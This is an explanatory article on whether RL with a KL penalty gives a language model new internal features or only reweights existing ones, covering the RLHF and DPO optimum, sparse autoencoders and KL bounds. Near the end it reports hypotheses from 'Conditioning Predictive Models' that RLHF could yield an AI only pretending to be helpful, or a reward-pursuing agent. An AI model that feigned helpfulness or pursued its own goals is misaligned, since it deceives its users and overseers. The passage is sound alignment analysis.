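# Does reinforcement learning with a KL penalty create new features in a language model, or only reweight existing ones?

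## What is being asked, and what would count as a new feature?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a standard way to change a language model's behaviour after its main training. The model generates answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The penalty limits this change by lowering the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two probability distributions differ. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

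The pseudonymous AI-safety writer porby has conjectured that reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty, as long as it is equivalent to conditioning the model, "shouldn't find new sorts of capability-relevant distinctions". The writer added that it may well collapse some internal features that no longer vary in the tuned model. If the conjecture is right, inspecting the reference model's features would cover the tuned model too. Otherwise, RL can add something that no inspection of the reference model would have revealed.

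The meaning of "conditioning" is important here. An *FAQ* on what porby calls goal-agnostic systems describes a language model as a predictor that starts with a very wide range of possible continuations, which each piece of context narrows. A prompt that sets up a dialogue narrows the range to what the characters might plausibly say, and one that implies a strong chess player narrows it to strong moves. The weights don't change in either case. The reasoning behind the conjecture is roughly that the model must already distinguish strong play from weak to predict games by players of every strength, so training it to always play well only selects among distinctions it already makes. Once it always plays well, its own games no longer include weak play to distinguish from strong, so the distinction might collapse.

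The conjecture therefore does not cover all RL. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby separates predictors that work like a Bayesian update on their input from models that have lost their calibration through fine-tuning or RL. Whether a KL penalty keeps a model in the first group during real training is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. porby proposed experiments on this question but did not report any.

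### The training pipeline, and new relative to what

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a pretrained model with one that also went through later training stages. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued with George W. Bush and then with what looks like stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both models produced the fact, but the later training changed what came after it.

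*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for those later stages. Developers first train the pretrained model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better and train a reward model on them. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model without its final layer, and it outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. In the RL step, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser updates the SFT model's weights.

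At every token of every answer, the developers subtracted a KL penalty measured from the SFT model. They did this because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that optimises hard against it can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. In words, the penalty compares two probabilities for the text that the tuned model has just written: the one the tuned model gave it and the one the reference model would have given it. The cost is small where the two agree. It is large where the tuned model keeps writing things that the reference model would almost never write. A coefficient, beta, sets how much this counts against the reward. (The models that OpenAI named InstructGPT had a further restraint, a term that rewarded them for still predicting pretraining text well, so the KL penalty was not the only thing holding them in place.)

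A newer variant, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct, for instance in mathematics or coding.

Calling a feature "new" requires naming the starting model it is compared with, and experiments differ in which one they use. The reference model is usually the SFT model, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. A feature that is absent from the pretrained model and present after RL may have arrived during SFT, in which case comparing only those two models would wrongly attribute it to RL. In some pipelines, RL also comes before SFT. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by first fine-tuning on more than 100,000 reasoning samples from R1-Zero, a model already trained with RL, and then starting the large RL run. A feature in the starting model of that run might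 already be a product of the RL that trained R1-Zero.

The answer may also depend on the amount of RL. Lambert describes the elicitation view, a looser relative of porby's conjecture, which holds that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour the pretrained model already had. Lambert finds this view useful but expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes. RL on DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and RL's share has been growing. A finding that a few hundred steps of RL created no new features may be weak evidence about a run a hundred times longer.

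### Features, latents and the sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, which the layers after it use as input. Individual numbers in the list seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The working assumption in most of this research is that directions do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising the claim in 2022: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as a sum:

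a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)·φₙ

Here a(x) is the activation on input x, each φ is a feature vector (a fixed direction with a length), and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in x. A layer usually has more features than dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for directions in activation space, the learned units of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The difference between the first two uses matters most here. From here on, "feature" means a property that the network represents, and "latent" means a unit in a separate tool, such as a sparse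 autoencoder, that researchers train to estimate those features.

That tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and keeps only a few of the resulting numbers, which are the strengths of the active latents. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has one fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves until this sum is close to the original activation.

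A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a layer with only three numbers per token, and a line of a worked solution that contains an arithmetic slip. Say the activation is (3.1, 5.2, 1.5). Out of a large dictionary two latents are active. One, which researchers have labelled "mathematical working", has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5. The other, labelled "this step contains an error", has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The decoder computes

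5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 4.0, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

which misses the true activation by (0.1, 0, −0.1). Real SAEs leave an error too, and whatever the network represents in that remainder goes unseen.

After training, researchers or a language model label each latent by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common. This often goes wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a latent for coffee that also responds to coffins. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further faults: latents that never activate, duplicate latents, single features that split across several latents, and dictionaries that differ when only the random seed changes. An SAE trained on the tuned model may therefore contain a latent that an SAE trained on the reference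 model lacks, even when no difference between the models explains it.

### Five things that training can do to a feature

We can use the same example feature, "this step contains an error", to ask what RL might do to a feature. Most of the vocabulary below comes from Masip and colleagues, who wanted to explain why networks forget old tasks while learning new ones. They experimented on a toy model and an image classifier, not a language model under RL, but the geometry is the same.

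RL might create the feature. Before training, activations on sound and faulty steps differ because the words differ, but no single direction separates faulty steps from sound ones across many problems. After training, one direction does. The conjecture rules out this outcome, and it is the only one that Masip and colleagues leave aside, because their toy model assumes a complete list of features. The closest equivalent in their model would be a feature vector growing from length zero. Without the requirement of a single direction, every distinction would count as an existing feature, because a big enough network attached to the reference model's activations could recover the words of the solution, redo the arithmetic and find the error.

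RL may also amplify a feature that already existed, so that its strength on the same line goes from 2 to 4. If researchers let each model write its own solutions and count how often the error feature is active, the count can rise merely because the tuned model writes more faulty steps, or quotes more of them to correct them, even if its response to any given line has not changed. To test for amplification in the stricter sense, researchers have to run both models on the same text.

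Suppression is the same change downwards, for example from 2 to 0.2. In the extreme case, the feature vector shrinks to zero and later layers can no longer recover the feature. This may be what porby means by "collapse", but the word could also mean that the feature is intact and activates less often. For example, if a tuned model stops making mistakes, its error feature will no longer activate on its own answers, but it might still respond exactly as before when a user pastes in a faulty solution. One reason to take this milder reading seriously is that in a toy model by Masip and colleagues, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient and stays unchanged. It fades only if the optimiser also applies weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights.

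A feature can also rotate. Suppose RL moves the error direction from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine between old and new is 0.96, and the feature marks the same lines as before. Nobody would call it new, but a test that requires directions to match exactly might classify it as new. To address this, porby suggested fitting a linear map from the tuned model's activations to the original model's before applying the original model's SAE, which would undo a plain rotation. Rotation can still do harm. Here the error direction has moved closer to the "mathematical working" direction, raising their overlap from 0.48 to 0.64. Masip and colleagues measure how much of a feature's direction is unshared by its allocated capacity, which is the square of the vector's squared length divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, itself included. With just these two features, the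 capacity of the error feature drops from 0.81 to 0.71, and later layers get a noisier signal.

The last possibility is that RL leaves the feature unchanged but changes how later layers use it. For example, a later layer might take a weighted sum of the three numbers, with a higher sum making the model more likely to stop and recheck its work. Before RL the weights are (1, 0, 0), so the error direction contributes 0 to the sum and the model continues after making a mistake. After RL the weights are (1, 0, 1), so the error direction contributes 0.8 per unit of strength, while "mathematical working" still contributes 0.6. The model has begun to correct itself, although RL has not added, strengthened or rotated any feature in the layer under study.

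This case is the hardest to describe in the conjecture's terms. The later layer may well have gained a direction of its own, something like "about to recheck", in which case using an old feature differently in one layer has created a new feature in another. "No new features" is then a claim about particular layers unless someone has looked at all of them. The answer also depends on how a feature is defined. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a direction gets its meaning from how training made the model use it in prediction. By that account, a direction with a new use is arguably a new feature even if its coordinates are unchanged. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* defines a feature as any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network, and by that definition the direction is still the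 old feature. The narrower reading, which separates use from representation, makes the conjecture easier to test. It also makes it easier for the conjecture to be true, since the model can then learn a good deal without contradicting it.

### Which distinctions are capability-relevant?

porby's claim is only about distinctions that bear on capability. A feature that marks where a LaTeX formula begins helps a model to lay out its answer. A feature that tracks whether a subtraction needs a borrow helps it to get the answer. If RL created the LaTeX feature from nothing, the conjecture would survive. If it created the borrowing feature, it would not.

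Grading can obscure this difference. Du and colleagues ran RL on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored each answer twice. The strict score required the right answer inside the required wrapper, while the lenient score ignored the wrapper. A model that learns only the wrapper improves its strict score but not its lenient one. A reasonable working test is therefore whether the lenient score depends on the feature.

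Researchers intervene on a model's activations to find out what a score depends on. Steering adds a feature's direction, scaled by a chosen amount, to the activations as the model runs, which tests whether the feature is sufficient for a behaviour. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution wherever it is active, which tests whether the feature is necessary. The two tests can give different answers. Du and colleagues found that removing a small set of arithmetic features cut accuracy substantially, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. Adding the same arithmetic features to the untuned model recovered only a small part of what RL had gained. Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model sustains across steps, which adding a constant vector cannot supply.

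Layout and ability are not fully separate, though. A feature for starting a new step looks like formatting, but a model that starts more steps writes out more intermediate results, which help it reach answers it would otherwise miss. Lambert uses long written-out reasoning to make a similar point against the idea that post-training is only about style. The lenient score captures such indirect effects, which is a reason to prefer it to judging a feature by what it looks like.

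A measure of ability must also distinguish problems a model rarely solves from those it never solves. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, and the samples are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5 percent but a pass@64 of about 96 percent. RL that raises this model's pass@1 to 90 percent has made it succeed more often at a problem it could already solve.

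### Outputs, features and abilities

People often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that the tuned model's outputs stay close to the reference model's, that its internal features stay the same, and that its abilities stay the same.

Prompting a model to give every answer in pirate slang changes its outputs a lot. The prompt doesn't alter any weights, so the network's feature directions stay the same, and its ability to do arithmetic stays nearly the same. In the rotation example, the features change, but outputs and abilities can stay the same if the later layers adjust. In the rechecking example, the layer's features stay fixed, but the model solves problems it used to get wrong. A small KL divergence in training also doesn't guarantee similar outputs on every prompt, because it is an average over prompts and answers. A model could behave exactly like its reference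 on 99 of 100 prompts, differ greatly on the other one, and still have a modest average.

Of these claims, the KL penalty applies directly only to the first, which is about outputs. It compares probabilities of text and has no term for activations or correct answers, so it can limit features or abilities only through its effect on outputs.

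## What does the KL penalty allow in theory?

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which one can write down without training anything. That solution is the best support the conjecture has.

Take a single prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a completion y, q(y) for the tuned model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

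J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

E_q is an average over completions from the tuned model q, and KL(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the same completions, measured in nats. If the reference model p gives an answer one time in ten and the tuned model always gives it, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

### The optimum

The best possible q is

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all completions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. As Dymetman (2026) shows in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the proof needs only one fact about KL divergence: it is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the p(y) terms cancel. The result is the form in which Zhang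 (2026) states it in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*:

J(q) = β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on q, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from q*, and only q* reaches the maximum.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus, which also gives a way to check it. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(q*(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every completion. If the value were higher for one completion, moving a little probability to it would raise the objective.

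For example, suppose the reference model has only three possible completions, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.788 and 0.201. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.689, gives the optimal probabilities. The table also shows the results for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| Completion | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
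|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.41 | almost 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.47 | almost 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | almost 1 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.30 | 4.6 |

At β = 1, the optimal model has a reward of 0.82 and a KL penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.52. The reference model's total is 0.32. A model that always wrote completion C would get a reward of 3 but a penalty of 4.6, so its total would be lower than the reference model's. At β = 0.1, always writing C is nearly optimal.

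This mathematics is not specific to language models. Dymetman traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and writes that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

### The reading as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and q* is the posterior. They wanted to explain why the penalty helps. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the target a distribution over many texts, which keeps much of the reference model's fluency and variety.

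exp(r/β) can be a probability only if no reward is positive. We can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which doesn't change the optimum because the constant cancels in Z. In the example, subtracting 3 makes the rewards −3, −2 and 0, so the evidence factors at β = 1 are 0.05, 0.14 and 1. We can then sample from the optimum using only the reference model, by drawing a completion, keeping it with probability equal to its evidence factor, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. About 8 percent of draws are kept, and these follow the distribution 0.41, 0.47, 0.12 exactly.

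Korbak and colleagues list such filtering as one of two families of methods for the same inference problem. RL belongs to the other, variational inference, which adjusts a model's weights until its distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate RL for agents whose weights the developer cannot access.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. As β approaches zero, q* approaches the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct, which is the same as sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer.

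*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, builds on this result. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that RLHF yields a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution. The worrying alternative is an agent that pursues reward. The paper rates the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and argues that if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. It also recommends using the logarithm of an estimated probability as the reward, which fits the Bayesian reading directly, or at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update.

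It raises a difficulty that also matters for features. A reward for helpfulness might produce the conditional "this is a very helpful AI" or the conditional "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The formula fixes a single distribution on the training prompts, so the two conditionals must agree there. They can differ on other prompts, where the objective has no term to separate them.

### DPO has the same optimum

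Many developers skip the RL step and fit the model to human preferences directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method known as DPO, starts from the formula for q* and runs it backwards. If q* is the optimum for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = β ln(q*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z

so a tuned model and its reference together define a reward. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which a person prefers completion y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Only a difference of rewards enters, and both completions answer the same prompt, so the awkward term β ln Z drops out. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the two models' probabilities:

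loss = −ln σ( β ln(q(y_w)/p(y_w)) − β ln(q(y_l)/p(y_l)) )

Here y_w is the completion the person preferred and y_l is the other one. In the three-completion example, people who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer C to A about 95 percent of the time, since σ(3) = 0.95. DPO at β = 1 would push the model until its log-ratio for C exceeded its log-ratio for A by 3, and the distribution 0.41, 0.47, 0.12 meets this condition.

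The equivalence between DPO and RL with a KL penalty holds only if people's choices roughly follow the Bradley–Terry model, the preference pairs cover the completions that matter, and the network can represent the solution. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, while RL trains on new samples from the model, so the two methods may follow different training paths and end at different solutions. But an argument about features that relies only on the form of the optimum applies to both methods if it applies to either.

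### From the optimum to "no new features"

The argument for the conjecture starts from the formula, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two completions with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other, and q* adds only a sorting of texts by reward to the reference model. If the network has already learned that sorting from predicting text, as in the chess example, RL only has to connect it to the choice of words. The filtering procedure reaches the optimum without changing any weights.

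That last step needs a caveat, because the filter has access to the scorer and a tuned network doesn't. The network must work out for itself whatever the scorer responds to, before the text is finished. Suppose that completion A opens with "The", and B and C both open with "Let". The reference model opens with "Let" 30 percent of the time. At β = 1 the optimum does so 59 percent of the time, because exp(r) averages 3.3 over the reference model's continuations after "Let" and only 1 after "The". To sample from q*, the network must predict at the first word how well each opening will turn out. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls β times the logarithm of such an average the soft value of the reference model. The reference model probably already has something close to this prediction for politeness, but it may not for the correctness of a long calculation.

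So the argument depends on a premise about what the reference model computes, which the formula for q* does not specify. A stronger conclusion might still hold if the penalty keeps the tuned model so close to the reference that a new feature could not meaningfully change its output.

### How far the penalty lets a probability grow

If the reference model gives a text probability zero, so does q*. For a language model, this limit excludes nothing, because the softmax function, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite completion that the generation rules permit has positive probability, but many correct ones are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would find them. They therefore measure which questions a model solves within a fixed number of samples.

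A usable limit comes from the size of the multiplying factor. Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so it cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. It follows that

q*(y)/p(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

and the same bound holds for the total probability of any set of completions, such as all correct solutions to a problem. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in 22,000 attempts, the optimum solves it about half the time. A problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts rises to about 2 percent, and one that it solves once in a billion stays at around 0.002 percent. At this setting the penalty does exclude something.

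Many settings are looser. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested β = 0.04 as a deliberately strong penalty for training on mathematics, and found that it delayed the collapse of training but gave clearly lower accuracy than the paper's own method. If the reward enters the objective with a range of 1, the bound is 72 billion at β = 0.04 and e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits, at β = 0.001. The second bound would allow training to make a model recite one particular string of 400 random digits almost every time. Learned reward models may also have a range well above 1, which loosens the bound in the same way as a smaller β.

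The bound is also relative to the reference model. ProRL, a recipe for long RL runs that Wu and colleagues study, periodically resets its reference to a more recent checkpoint. Two full rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05, with a bound of about 485 million. Zhang's method measures the penalty from the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, so it limits each step but sets no fixed limit on the total change.

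A cruder bound applies even if the network never reaches the optimum. If training improves the objective at all, the divergence from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is at most 10 nats per prompt. Whether 10 nats is restrictive depends on how much divergence a new feature requires.

### What a nat buys

A model might be given a string of 50 bits and asked whether the number of ones is odd, a property called parity. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so looking at only part of the string doesn't help. If the reference model answers in one word and guesses, giving each answer probability 0.5, then a model that always answers correctly has doubled the probability of the right word and reduced the other to zero. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n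 Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-outcome case for a different purpose, and there too the divergence never exceeds ln 2. At β = 0.1, the bound would permit 22,000-fold growth in a word's probability, far more than the doubling required here, and the optimum answers correctly 99.995 percent of the time.

To behave like this, the network has to compute parity. If no layer did so before training, then training created a new feature, and accuracy on the task depends entirely on it. But the reference model may already have computed parity without using it in its answer. In both cases the model starts with 50/50 guesses and ends at a divergence of 0.69 nats, so we can't tell from the divergence which one happened.

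The KL divergence measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how hard it is to decide where to move it. If a model drops a share m of the reference model's output probability and scales up the rest in proportion, its KL divergence from the reference is −ln(1 − m) nats. Dropping half gives 0.69 nats, whether the rule for dropping is a parity check on 50 bits or the presence of a swear word.

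Divergence can also be large when no feature has changed. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n completions from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. For n = 64, this can produce a divergence of ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats, more than four times the divergence from learning parity, but the network's weights and features stay the same. Beirami and colleagues proved that the general formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, although researchers had long treated it as exact. The bound is nearly exact when samples seldom repeat. If no single completion has a probability above one in a million, then by their result, the error for n = 64 is below 0.01 nats.

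Best-of-n is relevant to RL because the distribution it produces is close to the RL optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two converge in its idealised setting, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the conditions as bounded rewards and some regularity assumptions. A reader who favours new features could object that best-of-64 relies on an external scorer to choose the sample, and that a network trained to imitate it would have to do the scorer's work itself. This is a fair objection to using best-of-64 as evidence for the conjecture, but the example still shows that 3.2 nats of divergence is not evidence of a changed feature.

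Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove a more general result. They treat a model as an embedding, which maps each input to a vector, and an unembedding, which maps each possible output to a vector. The probability of an output depends on the dot product of the two vectors. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, there may be no linear map that does this even approximately. The proof starts with a model whose inputs fall into clusters, one for each output, and makes a second model by rearranging the clusters and their output vectors together. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers,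 so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero while their embeddings remain just as different.

Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers that perform similarly well but have substantially different representations. Their theorem compares two models built side by side, whereas RL starts from the reference model's weights, which makes such a rearrangement less likely. A rearranged model also doesn't necessarily make any distinctions that the other model lacks. The theorem does show that no KL divergence above zero is small enough to guarantee similar representations. Even a divergence of exactly zero guarantees similarity only in the final embedding, so the earlier layers can still differ.

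### Whether training gets there

So far we have compared the reference model with an ideal distribution, the posterior. Korbak and colleagues note that a real network's weights may be unable to express this distribution, in which case RL finds an approximation. The choice of algorithm then starts to matter. Zhang shows that two losses with the same perfect solution can lead to different results when the network cannot reach that solution.

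Some algorithms have a slightly different target. For example, an algorithm can apply the penalty to each token separately and score the token by the average reward of the reference model's continuations. In the "The" and "Let" example, this gives about 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 instead of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. Zhang gives the condition under which the token-level and whole-response targets agree, but it does not hold in general.

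A network may also be able to represent the optimum and still never learn it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of strings of bits. A quarter of the training examples included a worked solution giving the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. For 50 bits, the models learned the worked solutions quickly and reproduced them about a quarter of the time, but they guessed when they answered immediately. When the most probable token was chosen at each step, they still performed at chance after nearly 13 million training sequences. A shallow transformer can compute parity in one step, but researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn this grows exponentially with the length of the string.

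RL then raised their accuracy from chance to 100 percent after very few further samples, while their answers grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues explain this by amplification. Worked answers are right far more often than guesses, so rewarding correct answers makes worked ones more common in the training data, and the model soon writes nothing else. As the conjecture predicts, RL made a skill that was already in the model its default.

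The same starting model has a different KL-regularised optimum. At the end of pretraining, 25 percent of answers are worked and correct, 37.5 percent are immediate and correct by luck, and 37.5 percent are wrong. With a small β, the formula removes the wrong answers and keeps the odds among the correct ones, leaving 40 percent worked answers and 60 percent immediate ones. A network can only get all the immediate answers right by computing parity in one step. This optimum diverges from the starting model by 0.47 nats, compared with ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for writing out every solution, as the trained models did. A KL penalty would therefore have favoured the new feature over the reweighting. The models reweighted because one-step parity is so hard to learn.

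Functions that are hard to learn can sometimes still be learned. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that RL can teach a transformer functions that depend on only a few of their input bits, including parity. When Tsilivis and colleagues shortened the strings to 11 or 12 bits, ordinary pretraining eventually learned the task without any RL.

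Ordinary preference training also seems to miss the optimum. Distributions of the form q* earn the most reward possible for any given divergence from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* compared methods on writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, and DPO earned more reward than the standard RL algorithm, PPO, at every level of divergence. PPO must therefore have fallen short of the optimum. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n also earned more reward than KL-regularised RL for a given divergence.

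In theory, equally rewarded answers should keep their relative odds, but RL-tuned models often settle on one successful kind of answer and drop the others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this mode collapse as a systematic departure from the Bayesian result, and as a hint that there may be other, more worrying ones. *ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures. The divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the tuned model abandons things the reference would say, fell much more slowly. Because the penalty allows this loss of variety, it fits the second half of porby's conjecture, that features may collapse, better than the first.

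*Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes two ways the computation might change while the outputs still look like a conditional. First, a model that predicts people must have some machinery for predicting how they pursue goals. RL might initially make it predict a helpful agent, then remove the modelling around that agent and use the goal-pursuing machinery directly to choose outputs. This would put an old feature to a new use, which counts as no new feature only on the narrower reading of "feature". Second, a prompt supplies the condition as input, whereas a tuned model has to store it in its weights. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal from which the model can infer the right behaviour might be easier to store. The paper gives no proof or experimental evidence for either hypothesis.

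### What survives

If the reference model already computes what the reward depends on, and can predict it early enough to guide its choice of words, reaching the optimum requires only a change in how strongly existing features affect the output. Using those features is probably a shorter path than building substitutes, because training starts from weights that contain them. In the simplified model that Tsilivis and colleagues analyse, the number of RL rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare the worked solutions are, so the path can be short. Training on a model's own samples also tends to keep it near its starting point even without a penalty, which is another reason to expect reweighting.

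When the reward is for politeness, a house style or avoiding insults, this makes reweighting the natural first guess, and anyone who reports a new feature should have to show that the reference model lacked it. There is no such basis for that guess when the reward depends on computing something that wasn't useful in the reference model's training. A weak penalty allows the model to learn this computation, and even a fairly strong one does if the reference model already gives the right answers by chance often enough.

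## Is it the penalty that keeps the model close to where it started?

At the small values of beta that many developers use, the KL penalty permits almost any change in a model's outputs. Yet models usually stay fairly close to their starting point during RL, even in runs with no penalty. This seems to be mostly because in RL the model learns from its own answers.

### One step of training

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, say eight, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. The optimiser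 adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In RL, the reward raises the probability only of texts the model has just written. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the texts can come from a person or another model, and training makes them more probable even if the model was very unlikely to write them. Researchers call training on the current model's own samples "on-policy", because "policy" is the RL term for the model being trained.

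*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives that when every answer in a group is wrong, each reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts, but it can only pull the model back towards the reference. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent. For a group of 64, it is about 6 percent.

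This limit applies well before the penalty's own limit does. If the model solves a problem once in 22,000 attempts, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise its success rate to about one half. But only about one in 2,750 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and a typical run uses each prompt a few times at most. Training on easier problems might still raise the success rate, because all prompts share the same weights, and the harder problem would then start to provide a training signal of its own.

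### RL with the penalty switched off

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with RL that had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method, they trained many models with different settings, then compared how much each had learned with how much it had forgotten. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and coding.

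RL improved the new skill and left the old ones nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by getting considerably worse at other tasks. The loss was largest in mathematics, where the SFT models were imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

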